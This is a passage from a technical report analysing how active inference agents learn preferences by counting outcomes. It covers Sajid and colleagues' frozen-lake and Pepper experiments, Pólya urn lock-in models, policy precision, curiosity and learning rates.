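The preference counts in these experiments had a separate column for each time step. Sajid and colleagues show the columns as a heat map, before learning and after five episodes. Before learning, the agent prefers all three scores equally at every step. After five episodes, it prefers the neutral score for the first three time steps and a different score from then on.

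The change at the fourth step follows from the size of the lake. The agent is at position 1 at step 1, three moves from both the goal and the hole, so it can't reach either before step 4 and always observes a neutral score at steps 1, 2 and 3. If it goes straight to the hole, it observes a negative score for the remaining twelve steps.

The early preference for safe ice has no effect on what the agent does. All its policies lead to a neutral score at steps 2 and 3, so this preference changes every policy's rating by the same amount. As the researchers say, the agents learned preferences that varied with time. But on this lake the variation reflects how long the journey takes, and the agents never had to choose between arriving early and late.

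It is also unclear which score the agent in the heat map came to prefer. Sajid and colleagues first write that it learned to hide in holes, and then, of the same heat map, that it prefers safe patches for three time points and goal patches after that. The caption mentions neither holes nor goals. One of the two descriptions may be a slip, or the ten runs may have included agents of both types. On a symmetrical grid, the chance of all ten agents becoming hole-seekers is 1 in 1,024, so if they all did, the cause would more likely be a detail of the code, such as how it breaks ties between equally good actions, than the learning rule.

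It is also unclear whether the agents preferred a score or a position. The illustrated agents learned their preferences with the hole always on the same square, so an agent that prefers a negative score would behave identically to one that prefers the hole's square. The heat maps show only the counts for the score. If the agents also counted positions, those counts would have grown just as fast, since an agent stuck in the hole keeps observing the same position and score.

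In the main comparison, the researchers swapped the goal and the hole during the run. They could have told these preferences apart by making the same swap once an agent had settled into its habit. An agent that preferred the negative score would have looked for the hole on its new square, while one that preferred the position would have gone back to the old square, where the goal would now be.

### Later frozen-lake studies

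Sajid, Tigas and Friston used FrozenLake again in *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour* (2022). They gave their agents a fixed model of the environment and no external reward, and compared a lake that stayed the same with one that kept changing. On the unchanging lake, the agents became confident in their preferences and acted on them, as the hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers had. On the changing lake, they remained unsure what they preferred and kept exploring.

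Both results are consistent with learning by counting. An agent that repeats its route in an unchanging lake adds to the same few counts every time, whereas in a changing lake the same route leads to different outcomes, so the observations are spread more evenly.

The chapter opens with the example of a person who wears a raincoat in the rain and takes it off indoors. The authors conclude that their agents can also learn preferences that depend on context. The contrast between the two lakes is weaker evidence for this than the example suggests, because the person has a definite preference in each situation, whereas the agents on the changing lake became less certain of what they preferred.

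*Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* used a similar grid to compare Pepper with Nore, a mechanism that selects which memories can change an agent's preferences. The experiments ranged from a fixed map to a new map at every step. The agents' starting square varied only when the map did, so differences between the fixed and changing settings could come from the starting square as well as the map. Torresan and colleagues also used a 3×3 grid, but set all the preferences by hand.

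None of these studies repeats the 2019 experiments with more runs, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. A replication would take little work, because Sajid and colleagues released their code and their agents settled within about five episodes. Four hundred runs would be enough to estimate the proportion of hole-seeking agents to within about five percentage points.

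## Why can the first few outcomes decide the final preference?

The first few outcomes can decide the final preference because the agent counts the results of its own choices. Its counts affect what it chooses, and its choices add to the counts, a loop that Sajid and colleagues describe in Pepper as a flow in both directions. The counts therefore have no fixed proportion to approach. If the agent only watched tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, its counts would approach 70% heads however the first tosses fell.

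A small model, simplified and worked out for this report, shows what the loop can do. It is not a published result about active inference agents, although mathematicians have studied the same equations for decades.

### Pólya's urn

Assume that each policy leads with certainty to one outcome, and that the agent has nothing left to learn about its surroundings, so the epistemic value is zero. The agent looks one step ahead, observes one outcome per episode and adds 1 to its count. If it uses the mean of its preference counts, G for the policy that leads to outcome i is −ln(cᵢ/Σc). Putting this into the softmax gives

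P(i) = (cᵢ/Σc)^γ / Σⱼ (cⱼ/Σc)^γ = cᵢ^γ / Σⱼ cⱼ^γ.

The probability of choosing an outcome is therefore proportional to its count raised to the power γ, the policy precision.

With γ = 1, this probability is the outcome's share of the counts. The agent then behaves like Pólya's urn, which holds balls of different colours. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

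Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, with counts of (1, 1). The agent is equally likely to choose either at first. If the first outcome is A, the counts become (2, 1), and the agent chooses A again with probability 2/3. After two A's, the probability is 3/4. An agent that uses the expected logarithm repeats A slightly more often, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82, because one observation of A puts its expected logarithm 1 nat above B's.

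The order of the outcomes doesn't affect a sequence's probability. The sequence A, A, B has probability ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and A, B, A and B, A, A each have probability ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12. Together, these three sequences give a 1/4 probability of getting two A's in three episodes, the same as for zero, one or three A's. After n episodes, every number of A's from 0 to n is equally likely.

Over a long run, A's share of the counts settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Identical agents in identical surroundings therefore end up with different preferences. One in five will prefer one outcome to the other by more than nine to one, while others will be close to indifferent. Pemantle notes that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the final value is random, and that researchers in several fields have rediscovered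 this result. Economists call the effect "lock-in".

The early outcomes have most of the influence. Across many such agents, the first n outcomes account for n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share. The first outcome alone accounts for a third, the first two for half, and the first 18 for 90%. The outcome that came first ends up with the larger share in 75% of agents, and in 87.5% of those whose first two outcomes were the same.

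This happens partly because later outcomes barely move the share. The hundredth can't shift it by even one percentage point. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) makes a similar point about the counts behind an agent's likelihood, transitions and initial states, which entrench beliefs as they accumulate unless the agent also forgets. But those counts describe the world, so further observations still move a mistaken belief slowly towards the right answer. The urn has no right answer, so the share is as likely to drift further from its starting value as to return to it.

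An observer could not tell such an agent from one that had a fixed preference all along. By de Finetti's theorem, a sequence whose probability doesn't depend on its order looks exactly like repeated tosses of a coin with some unknown bias. Each agent behaves as if it had drawn a bias at random before its first episode and then followed it. This partly answers the worry that an agent's own choices are not independent draws from C. With γ = 1 and the mean rule, Bayesian updating fits the agent's history perfectly, even though the bias it appears to estimate did not exist beforehand.

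With more than two outcomes, the final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. The distribution that describes one agent's initial uncertainty therefore also describes how final preferences vary across a population of agents. For three outcomes starting at (1, 1, 1), the final preferences are spread evenly over all possible combinations of shares, and an agent's favourite outcome has an average share of 61%. Higher starting counts weaken the effect of the first outcome. With two outcomes, the agent repeats its first choice with probability 0.55 if both counts start at 5, and 0.92 if they start at 0.1.

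### Policy precision

The share settles at a random value only when γ is exactly 1. If γ is higher, the agent eventually chooses one outcome and never returns to the other, and if γ is lower, the shares become equal.

| Policy precision | Second choice repeats the first | Agents that never choose the other outcome | First outcome ends up ahead | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = ½ | 59% | 0% | No lasting lead | Equal shares |
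| γ = 1 | 67% | 0% | 75% | A random share |
| γ = 2 | 80% | 54% | 88% | One outcome for ever |
| γ = 4 | 94% | 92% | 97% | One outcome for ever |
| Strict choice of the best policy | 100% | 100% | 100% | One outcome for ever |

According to *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023), every choice after some point goes to the same outcome if and only if the sum 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … is finite, which requires γ to be greater than 1.

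Herman Rubin explained where this sum comes from with an argument that Pemantle reproduces. In the argument, each outcome has an alarm clock. When an outcome's count is c, its clock rings after a random time that averages 1/c^γ, and each ring adds one to the count. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the order of the rings has the same probabilities as the order of the agent's choices.

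The sum is then the average time a clock takes to ring infinitely many times. For γ = 2 it is only 1.64. The rings speed up so much that one clock rings infinitely many times while the other has rung only a few times. The agent's choices follow the order of the rings, so it eventually stops choosing the slower clock's outcome. At γ = 1 or below, the sum is infinite, so both clocks keep ringing forever and the agent keeps choosing both outcomes.

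With γ above 1, chance still decides which outcome wins, but it does so early. At γ = 2, an outcome that comes up in the first two episodes goes on to win 98% of the time. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite proofs that the trailing outcome's chance of winning falls exponentially with the number of observations already made, and that the number of times the losing outcome occurs has a heavy-tailed distribution. Most agents settle quickly, but a few take very long and would appear undecided in a short experiment.

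When γ is below 1, the early outcomes lose their influence, though sometimes very slowly. For γ between ½ and 1, the distance from equal shares shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as many observations. In an experiment of ordinary length, an agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore look much like one with γ = 1, and two agents with γ = 0.9 could show different preferences throughout.

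Using the expected logarithm instead of the mean doesn't change the threshold, because the two give almost the same preferences when counts are large. But it makes strong preferences more common. At γ = 1, a little over a third of agents would end up preferring one outcome by more than nine to one, compared with a fifth under the mean.

Pepper agents also choose strictly, but they don't commit to an outcome after one observation because they sample their preferences. In the two-outcome model, an agent that has seen A n times but has never seen B picks B with probability (½)^(n+1), which is 25% after one observation and 1.6% after five. About 58% of agents that see A first never choose B, close to the figure for a softmax agent with γ = 2. The others choose B at least once, but they also eventually settle on a single outcome.

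The same threshold appears in other fields. Pemantle describes a model of nerve cells by Khanin and Khanin, in which one cell is chosen to grow at each step, with probability proportional to a power of its length. If the power is above 1, eventually only one cell keeps growing, and it could become the axon, the neuron's long output fibre. If the power is below 1, the lengths become equal. The economist W. Brian Arthur used a similar urn for competing technologies, such as VHS and Betamax videotape, where each sale of a technology makes further sales of it more likely.

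Policy precision can change over time. In the 2019 simulations by Sajid and colleagues, it rises when new evidence shifts an agent's beliefs towards policies with low G, so the same agent can be below the threshold at one time and above it at another.

### States the agent cannot leave

In the model so far, each episode adds one count, whereas a direct trip to the hole or the goal on the frozen lake adds 12. Absorbing states amplify the loop because they add more counts per visit and make the resulting preference matter more when the agent plans.

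Suppose both outcomes are absorbing, the agent keeps a single list, and each visit adds 12 counts. One visit takes the counts from (1, 1) to (13, 1), just as a learning rate of 12 would. Even at γ = 1, with only one step of planning, the agent then returns to the same outcome with probability 0.93. The urn behaves as though it had started with a twelfth of a ball of each colour, and 84% of agents end up preferring one outcome by more than nine to one, compared with 20% when each visit adds one count.

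The effect on planning arises because G adds up over time steps. If a policy keeps the agent in an absorbing state for H of the steps it plans, the probability of choosing that outcome is proportional to c^(γH), so the threshold is γH = 1. An agent with γ = 1 is above the threshold once its plans include two steps in the absorbing state, and an agent that plans all 12 steps is above it for any γ greater than 1/12.

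This also applies when the agent keeps a separate column of counts for each time step. One fall into the hole adds one count to each of 12 columns, but a plan that covers all 12 steps combines these small preferences. With γ = 1, the odds of returning to the hole rather than trying the goal are 2¹² to 1, or about 4,000 to 1.

In the 2019 frozen lake simulations, Sajid and colleagues drop any policy that is no more than 1/128 as probable as the best one, which makes lock-in even stricter. Since 2⁷ is 128, a single fall rules out the goal if the agent's plans include seven steps in the hole and γ is 1. The simple model can therefore produce agents that fall into a hole once and keep going back. With plans of only three moves, the odds after one fall would be 2 to 1.

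Absorbing states can also remove chance from the final preference. Suppose A is a trap that adds ten counts per visit, while B is an outcome the agent observes once before the episode ends. At γ = 1, with one step of planning, B's count grows only as the tenth root of A's, up to a random factor, by a result Pemantle gives for urns that add different numbers of balls for different colours. When A has a million counts, B has about four times that random factor. Every agent comes to prefer the trap, including those that started with a run of B's.

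In a world with a single trap, agents that learn by counting would probably come to prefer the trap simply because they spend so long there. Neither the hole nor the goal had this advantage in the symmetrical frozen lake.

### Outcomes that are easier to reach

In real environments, outcomes are rarely equally easy to reach. If two policies lead to A and only one leads to B, the probability of A is the sum of the two policies' softmax probabilities, so the odds of A against B become 2 × c_A^γ to c_B^γ. Gottfried and Grosskinsky treat such cases by giving each outcome a fixed "fitness" that multiplies its count term, here 2 for A and 1 for B.

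At γ = ½, every agent ends up choosing A 80% of the time. This is more than the two-thirds expected from the number of policies alone, because the counts amplify the difference. At γ = 1, A's share approaches 100% in every agent, however small A's advantage, so the final share is no longer random as it is in the symmetrical urn. Agents still choose B occasionally, but less and less often.

Above the threshold, chance again affects which outcome an agent settles on. With γ = 2, about 80% of agents settle permanently on A and 20% on B. If agents instead choose among the three policies at random at first and then always take the best one, a third settle on B. A more precise agent is thus more likely to settle on the outcome that is harder to reach, because it is less likely to give up an early preference. Arthur similarly concluded that an inferior technology can monopolise a market through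 early luck.

Outcomes can also differ in how strongly they reinforce themselves. If the agent reaches one absorbing state sooner than another, it spends more steps there, and that state has a higher exponent γH. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) analyses such urns and finds that lock-in can happen late and suddenly. When the eventual winner has much stronger feedback and lock-in comes late, the losing outcome typically occurs on most of the early steps and then never again. In such cases, an agent's early record would suggest the wrong final preference.

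### Curiosity

An agent that still has something to learn chooses by how much information each option would give it, as well as by its counts. Suppose it has chosen A once, so that its counts are (2, 1), and that choosing B would give it b nats more information than choosing A again. The odds of repeating A are then (2/e^b)^γ to 1. If b is ln 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit), the extra information cancels the preference created by one observation, and the two choices are equally likely. After two A's, cancelling the preference would take 1.10 nats.

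The agent gradually runs out of things to learn, but its outcome counts remain, so curiosity in this model can only delay the effect of early outcomes. The frozen-lake agents that explored before settling on the hole followed this pattern.

The delay can still change the final preference. Suppose curiosity leads the agent to try both outcomes equally often, so its counts are (4, 4) when it has nothing left to learn. At γ = 1, only about 0.5% of such agents would end up preferring one outcome by more than nine to one, compared with 20% of those starting from (1, 1). At γ = 2, every agent still settles on a single outcome, but the next one it observes has less influence. The agent repeats it with probability 0.61, compared with 0.80 when starting from (1, 1).

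## When does the agent explore, and when does it satisfy its preferences?

An agent explores as long as the value of the information from an unfamiliar option exceeds the value of the preferred outcomes from a familiar one. Both values are in nats, so G can add them. The value of learning the likelihood falls roughly in inverse proportion to the likelihood counts, while the gap between learned preferences grows with the logarithm of the preference counts. If the agent keeps meeting the same outcome, its preference for that outcome eventually outweighs its curiosity.

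### How fast curiosity fades

*Planning and navigation as active inference* divides epistemic value into salience, which is information about the current hidden state, and novelty, which is information about the model's parameters. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains that the formula for novelty depends on the inverses of the counts, so novelty becomes small after long exposure to the same observations.

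In the tutorial example by Smith and colleagues, the simulated agent expects to be in one hidden state with probability 0.9 and in another with 0.1, and each state can produce two outcomes. The likelihood counts are (0.25, 0.75) for the first state and (1, 1) for the second. The script then multiplies every count by 10 and by 100, which makes the agent surer of its predicted outcomes without changing them. Multiplying the counts by 10 reduced the novelty to a tenth.

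| Likelihood counts | Novelty in the tutorial, in nats | Exact expected information, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75) and (1, 1) | 0.505 | 0.261 |
| Ten times larger | 0.0505 | 0.044 |
| A hundred times larger | 0.00505 | 0.0047 |

The last column uses the exact formula from *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026). The paper also shows where the tenfold steps come from. Under the usual approximation, one more observation of an outcome with M categories is worth (M − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the sum of the counts for that hidden state. This value doesn't depend on how the counts are divided among the outcomes.

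Wu and colleagues prove that this approximation never understates the exact value. The error is small once the counts are large, but it can be very large at the start. For example, *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) simulated a rat whose likelihood counts began at 1/64. With two possible outcomes, the approximation values a first observation at 16 nats. The exact value is 0.67, and the maximum possible is 0.69. The rat made 64 moves, updated its counts after each one, and covered the area almost optimally because it avoided places it had already been.

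According to *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, however, salience doesn't shrink as the counts grow, but it does disappear once the agent has resolved the hidden state. For example, a driver who knows a city perfectly still has to look at the traffic lights to see whether they're red.

In a simulation in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), an agent's curiosity shifted from a gate, whose workings it had to learn across many trials, to a cue that resolved an uncertainty within the trial. As the error in its beliefs about the gate fell from 0.83 to 0.18, it probed the gate less and visited the cue more. A standard planner with a novelty term made the same shift and last probed the gate on trial 15. When the researchers reset the counts after every trial, the agent never stopped probing the gate.

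### The point where the familiar outcome wins

Suppose an agent opens one of two boxes in each episode and finds either a red or a blue ball. Its likelihood counts start at ¼ for each colour in each box, and its preference counts start at 2 for each colour. This makes it more inclined to explore than the 3×3 frozen-lake agents, whose likelihood and preference counts started at 5 and 1 respectively. So far it has opened only the left box and has always found red.

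| Red balls found in the left box | Extra information from the right box | Extra log preference from the left box | Probability of choosing the left box at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.96 | 82% |

In the third row, after three red balls, the likelihood counts for the left box are (3.25, 0.25), so the agent expects red there with probability 0.93. It expects red in the right box with probability 0.5. Its preference counts are (5, 2), which puts red ahead of blue by ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. The left box therefore has an advantage of (0.93 − 0.5) × 0.92 = 0.39 nats. The right box offers 0.43 nats of information and the left box still offers 0.08, a difference of 0.35 nats.

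An agent that always takes the policy with the lowest G would open the right box after one or two red balls, but not after three. A softmax agent with γ = 1 changes its choice probabilities so gradually that an observer would need to see hundreds of choices to notice the switch.

The right box offers the same 0.43 nats of information after 100 episodes as after one. It can never offer more than that, while the preference for red keeps growing.

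Exploring can also teach the agent enough that it stops exploring. If it opens the right box after two red balls and finds blue, its preference counts become (4, 3). Red leads by only 0.29 nats, but the agent now has a good idea of which box holds which colour. The left box's advantage of 0.21 nats in log preference is larger than the right box's advantage of 0.07 nats in information, so the agent goes back to the left. If it finds red in the right box instead, either box would satisfy its preference. The left box's advantage drops to 0.06 nats, slightly less than the 0.07 nats of extra information, so the agent opens the right box again.

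Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, derived a formula for how long this kind of exploration lasts. They used active inference to choose a treatment for each participant in an online experiment, with a fixed preference for successful outcomes. If one treatment's expected log preference is Δ nats lower than the better treatment's, the agent abandons the inferior treatment once that treatment has about 1/(2Δ) counts. That is about 50 counts for a difference of 0.01 nats and five for 0.1 nats.

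With ten treatments whose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.22, their formula gives about 84 trials of exploration when the agent prefers success to failure by 0.1 nats, and none when the preference is above roughly 0.5 nats. The formula is an idealisation, but it matched their simulations over a broad range of settings. Preferences learned by counting can pass 0.5 nats almost immediately. If both counts start at 1, a single observation creates a preference of 0.69 nats for the observed outcome.

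### When curiosity ends too early

Strong preferences affect what an agent learns about its world. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) compared agents with uniform preferences to agents whose preferences changed with internal needs such as hunger and thirst. Over 30 episodes of 150 steps, the agents with changing preferences visited a smaller share of the possible levels of these internal signals, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Their models were slightly more accurate for the levels they had visited but less accurate over all levels. The preferences were not part of the formula for updating the likelihood counts, and affected which counts grew only by changing where the agent went.

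*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) suggests that poor settings don't fully explain this. It proves that, for agents with fixed rewards, novelty falls too quickly to protect an agent from its own estimation errors. For an event with a probability of one half, the typical error in the estimate falls tenfold between 100 and 10,000 observations, from 0.05 to 0.005. Novelty, which is the agent's incentive to correct that error, falls a hundredfold over the same period, from about 0.005 nats to 0.00005.

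An unlucky run of early results can therefore make the best action look worse than it is, and the remaining novelty may be too small to make the agent try it again. For any fixed weight on novelty, Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states and two actions in which a greedy agent permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1 in 24. A larger weight only delays this. An agent that chooses by softmax never permanently abandons the best action, but it keeps choosing bad actions at a constant rate.

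Their remedy is to use the square root of novelty, scaled by the range of values at stake. With a fixed reward, the corrected agent has no better guarantee than methods that count visits. It has an advantage when goals depend on the agent's own data, as counted preferences do. Under such goals, a conventional method whose exploration bonus covers only errors relevant to the present goal can get stuck, while the corrected agent, starting from a uniform prior, remains optimistic about every possible goal. But the guarantee covers only how well an agent pursues its current goal, so an agent could still acquire a goal from a chance event in its first episode.

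In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent is sure to keep learning if the weight it gives to information is at least as large as the lowest ratio of expected penalty to information offered among its options. If the option with the lowest ratio has a penalty of 0.2 nats and offers 0.05 nats of information, the weight must be at least 4 to meet this condition. If the information falls to 0.005 nats and the penalty stays the same, the weight must rise to 40. The standard formula for G keeps it at 1. Li and colleagues suggest raising the weight when the expected information becomes small, which would counteract the usual decline in exploration.

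### Pepper's world model

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues used Pepper to study this trade-off in worlds too large for hand-written tables of probabilities. A neural network converts each image the agent sees into discrete latent categories, which serve as its hidden states. Another network predicts which categories will follow an action, and a decoder turns categories back into images. While the agent initially acts at random, the networks adjust their weights to reconstruct what it saw and predict what comes next.

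Once the researchers freeze the weights, the agent plans by running the model forward under different policies and computing G for each. One version of the agent counts latent states, and the other counts reward categories, such as the neutral score of an ordinary tile.

| | Matrix-based agent on the 3×3 lake | Pepper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 18 combinations that the designers listed | Latent categories that the network found in images |
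| Likelihood and transitions | Tables of probabilities | Weights of neural networks |
| What changes while preferences form | Preference counts, and likelihood counts in some runs | Preference counts only |
| How preferences are stored | A separate column for each time step | One running total for each category |
| Choice of policy | Softmax | Lowest G under sampled preferences |

Freezing the weights removes half of the mechanism in the box example, because observations can no longer improve the agent's model. The agent can still become more certain about its current state. Any value its planner gives to information about the model's parameters no longer falls as the agent revisits a place. Any shift from exploration to preference satisfaction within a run must therefore come mainly from the growing preference counts.

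This makes Pepper a cleaner test of preference learning than an agent that learns everything at once. The result may not hold for agents that keep learning about their world, because their novelty would decline while their preferences grew.

The latent categories also make learned preferences harder to interpret. In the 3×3 lake, the researchers could see from a row of counts that an agent preferred a negative score. A latent category has no such label, so they have to work out what it represents from the images it corresponds to or from where the agent goes.

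### The 16×16 frozen lake

Ten agents spent 50 episodes of 50 steps on a frozen lake with 16×16 tiles. The map either stayed the same throughout or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps. Agents updated their preferences only after each episode, so an agent whose map changed every ten steps combined its experience of about five maps in a single update.

An agent that never pauses or turns back can visit at most 51 of the 256 tiles in one episode, including its starting tile. The researchers therefore needed a way to tell whether it went to different parts of the lake in different episodes. They used the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. For two trajectories X and Y, it is

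H(X, Y) = max{ maxₓ d(x, Y), maxᵧ d(y, X) },

where d(x, Y) is the distance from a point x on the first trajectory to the nearest point on the second. In other words, take the point on either trajectory that is farthest from the other trajectory, and measure that gap.

Suppose two trajectories start in the same corner. One runs four tiles along the top edge, and the other runs four tiles down the side. The end of each is four tiles from the nearest point of the other, so their Hausdorff distance is 4. Identical trajectories have a distance of 0.

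The measure captures variety between trajectories, which is only one part of exploration. An agent that visits the same 51 tiles in every episode scores 0, even though it covers as much ground as it can each time. An agent that stays at home in one episode and makes a single ten-tile trip in the next scores 10. The measure also ignores the order of visits and the time spent on each tile, so it can't show whether an agent passed through a place or settled there.

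### Movement and volatility

On the unchanging lake, agents that learned preferences over states developed precise preferences and stayed within a limited area. This is consistent with the counting mechanism, since the same few counts keep growing.

Agents explored most at the middle level of volatility. When the map changed at every step, they again restricted their movements and returned to two preferred places. If volatility simply spread the counts more evenly and weakened the preferences, agents should have explored most at the highest volatility.

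The agents that counted reward categories mostly learned to prefer the neutral tile, because most of the lake's tiles are neutral. Suppose an agent spends 40 of its 50 steps on neutral tiles and 10 on holes. After one episode, the counts are 41 and 11, and neutral leads by 1.32 nats. After 50 such episodes, the counts are 2,001 and 501, but the lead is only 1.38 nats, so the agent has learned roughly how common each tile is.

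This preference gives the agent little direction. If four-fifths of the tiles are neutral, about 205 of the 256 satisfy it equally well, and all routes that avoid non-neutral tiles get the same extrinsic value. But on the 3×3 lake, an agent that went straight to the hole or the goal spent most of the episode there, so its counts favoured a particular destination. A preference for a common outcome can be as precise as one for a rare outcome but have much less effect on where the agent goes.

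Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute continued exploration on changing lakes to the agents' uncertainty about their preferences. The agents may instead have become confident that they have no favourite outcome, so that curiosity determines where they go. By the end of a run, each agent has added 2,500 observations to its counts. If these fall evenly into ten categories, each count is about 250, and the log preferences for any two categories in a draw from the Dirichlet distribution typically differ by less than 0.1 nats.

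If the same observations fall into 1,000 categories, each category has a count of only about 3.5. Two log preferences in a sample then differ by about 0.65 nats on average, although the agent has seen both categories equally often. With each draw, the agent acts on different arbitrary preferences, which could also send it to many parts of the lake. The Hausdorff distance can't distinguish this agent, whose preferences are poorly determined, from an indifferent one, because both would appear to explore.

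### Different starting places

The agents on the unchanging lake started every episode from the same tile, while those on the changing lakes started each episode from a new one. Changing the starting tile by itself spreads the trajectories apart.

Measured by the Hausdorff distance between its trajectories, an agent that never moves can appear to explore widely if its starting tile varies. On the unchanging lake, all its trajectories are the same single point, so the distance is 0. If its starting tile is instead drawn at random from the whole 16×16 grid, two of its trajectories are on average about 8.3 tiles apart.

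The problem remains when agents move. If an agent always stays within two tiles of where it starts, the distance between two trajectories can be at most 2 when the starting tile is fixed, but would average at least 6.3 when starting tiles are random. The difference between the unchanging lake and the changing ones could therefore arise without any difference in curiosity or preferences.

Where the agent starts also affects its preferences. If it begins all 50 episodes on the same tile and stays nearby for the first ten steps of each, the surroundings of that tile supply a fifth of its counts. An agent that starts somewhere new each time spreads the same number of observations over different parts of the lake. So the precise preferences on the unchanging lake could come from the fixed start as well as the fixed map.

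The confound does not apply to comparisons among the four changing lakes, since agents started from new tiles in all of them. The peak at the middle level of volatility is therefore better evidence that volatility matters. In the lake that changed at every step, agents returned to the same two places even though they started from different tiles, so their starting tiles can't explain why they converged.

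The formula for G suggests why exploration might peak at intermediate volatility. Information affects the agent's choice only if some policies offer more of it than others. An agent that knows the map of an unchanging lake has little to learn anywhere, while on a lake that changes at every step, every place may be equally uncertain. In both cases, epistemic value is about the same for all policies and cancels out, so even a weak preference can decide the choice. At intermediate volatility, the agent has recent knowledge of some places and outdated knowledge of others, which gives it a reason to go to particular parts of the lake. The published results don't directly test this explanation, which assumes that what the agent can learn depends on where it goes.

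The explanation would apply equally to agents that can't learn preferences. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues ran such agents for comparison, and those agents' behaviour also changed with volatility, so some of the effect of volatility on movement has nothing to do with preference counts. The effect of preference learning is the difference in exploration between agents that learn preferences and agents that can't, at the same level of volatility and from the same starting tiles. Comparing only preference-learning agents across the unchanging and changing lakes mixes the effects of learned preferences, curiosity and starting places.

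Ten agents are also a small sample for comparing five levels of volatility. The preferences an agent forms in early episodes influence the later ones, so its 50 episodes aren't independent. An agent that happens to settle on one corner of the lake will contribute dozens of similar trajectories.

These agents kept all their counts throughout the run. The researchers also ran an experiment in which agents had a short memory.

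### Grey walls in TileWorld

The other test environment, TileWorld, is a simulated three-dimensional room that agents see through a camera. Pepper agents came to prefer looking at the room's grey walls.

A curious agent would have little reason to do this, since a blank wall provides almost no information. But an agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is and sees the same thing again, while an agent that crosses the room sees something different at each step. If a view of the wall lasts five steps and other views last one, the wall gains five counts per encounter, and its lead over each of the others approaches ln 5, or 1.61 nats, even if the agent encounters every view equally often. The hole in the 3×3 lake gained counts for a similar reason, although an agent in TileWorld can turn away from the wall at any time.

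The way the network divides images into categories can strengthen this effect. Views of a grey wall look alike and may share a latent category, while views of the rest of the room vary more. Suppose the agent faces a wall in 30% of its steps, and the network puts all of these views in one category. If the other 70% fall evenly into 20 categories, each accounts for only 3.5%. The agent then prefers the wall to each of them by about 2.15 nats, even though it spends most of its time looking elsewhere. If the network instead divided the wall views evenly among ten categories, each would account for 3% of the steps, and the agent would slightly prefer the rest of the room.

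The designers never chose grey walls as a goal, and the agent's preference for them depends partly on a network the designers trained for another purpose. This illustrates their warning that such agents are hard to control.

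## How do the learning rate and forgetting shape the preferences?

The learning rate sets how much one observation weighs against the agent's initial indifference, and the forgetting rate sets how long that weight lasts. Both rates affect which preferences the agent ends up with and how quickly it forms them.

### Starting counts and the learning rate

Suppose both preference counts in the two-outcome urn start at c₀ and each observation adds η. If the agent uses the mean of its counts and γ = 1, it chooses outcome A with probability

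P(A) = (c₀ + ηn_A) / (2c₀ + ηn_A + ηn_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times it has observed A and B. Dividing the top and bottom by η leaves only the ratio c₀/η. An agent that starts at 10 and adds 10 per observation therefore behaves exactly like one that starts at 1 and adds 1. The ratio is the number of observations that each starting count is worth.

In the long run, A's share of the counts follows a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, with both parameters equal to c₀/η. With c₀ = 1, three learning rates produce very different populations of agents:

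| Learning rate η | Second choice repeats the first | First outcome ends up ahead | Final share between 40% and 60% | One outcome preferred by more than 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 59% | 63% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 88% | 8% | 62% |

At a low learning rate, the agent tries both outcomes many times before its counts differ much, so early chance differences can average out.

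Only the ratio c₀/η matters at other values of the policy precision γ too, but it doesn't change the threshold for lock-in. With γ = 2, every agent still settles on one outcome for good. An agent repeats its first choice with probability 0.55 at η = 0.1, 0.80 at η = 1 and 0.96 at η = 4. Researchers who fit this model to recorded choices can't estimate c₀ and η separately, since doubling both doesn't change the model's behavior.

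Agents that don't use the mean are sensitive to the size of the counts as well as their ratio. For example, counts of (2, 1) and (20, 10) for outcomes A and B have the same mean, so an agent that uses the mean prefers A by 0.69 nats in both cases. An agent that uses the expected logarithm prefers A by 1 nat in the first case and 0.72 nats in the second. An agent that samples its preferences, as Pepper does, ranks A first in 75% of draws from (2, 1) and 97% of draws from (20, 10).

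The number of outcomes also matters, because each outcome adds its own starting count to the total. The pymdp grid-world tutorial starts each transition count at 1 divided by the number of states, so the counts for each state and action add up to 1. If an agent with 64 outcomes set its preference counts this way, a single observation at η = 1 would raise the observed outcome's share of the total count to 51%. With starting counts of 1, its share would be only 3%.

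### Three kinds of forgetting

A learning rate can't make a count fall. *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments* (Pancham, 2021) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a disappointing result lowers an estimated value. With a forgetting rate, counts can fall as well as rise. The three common ways to forget have very different effects on lock-in.

The simplest is to shrink every count by the same fraction at each update and then add the new observation:

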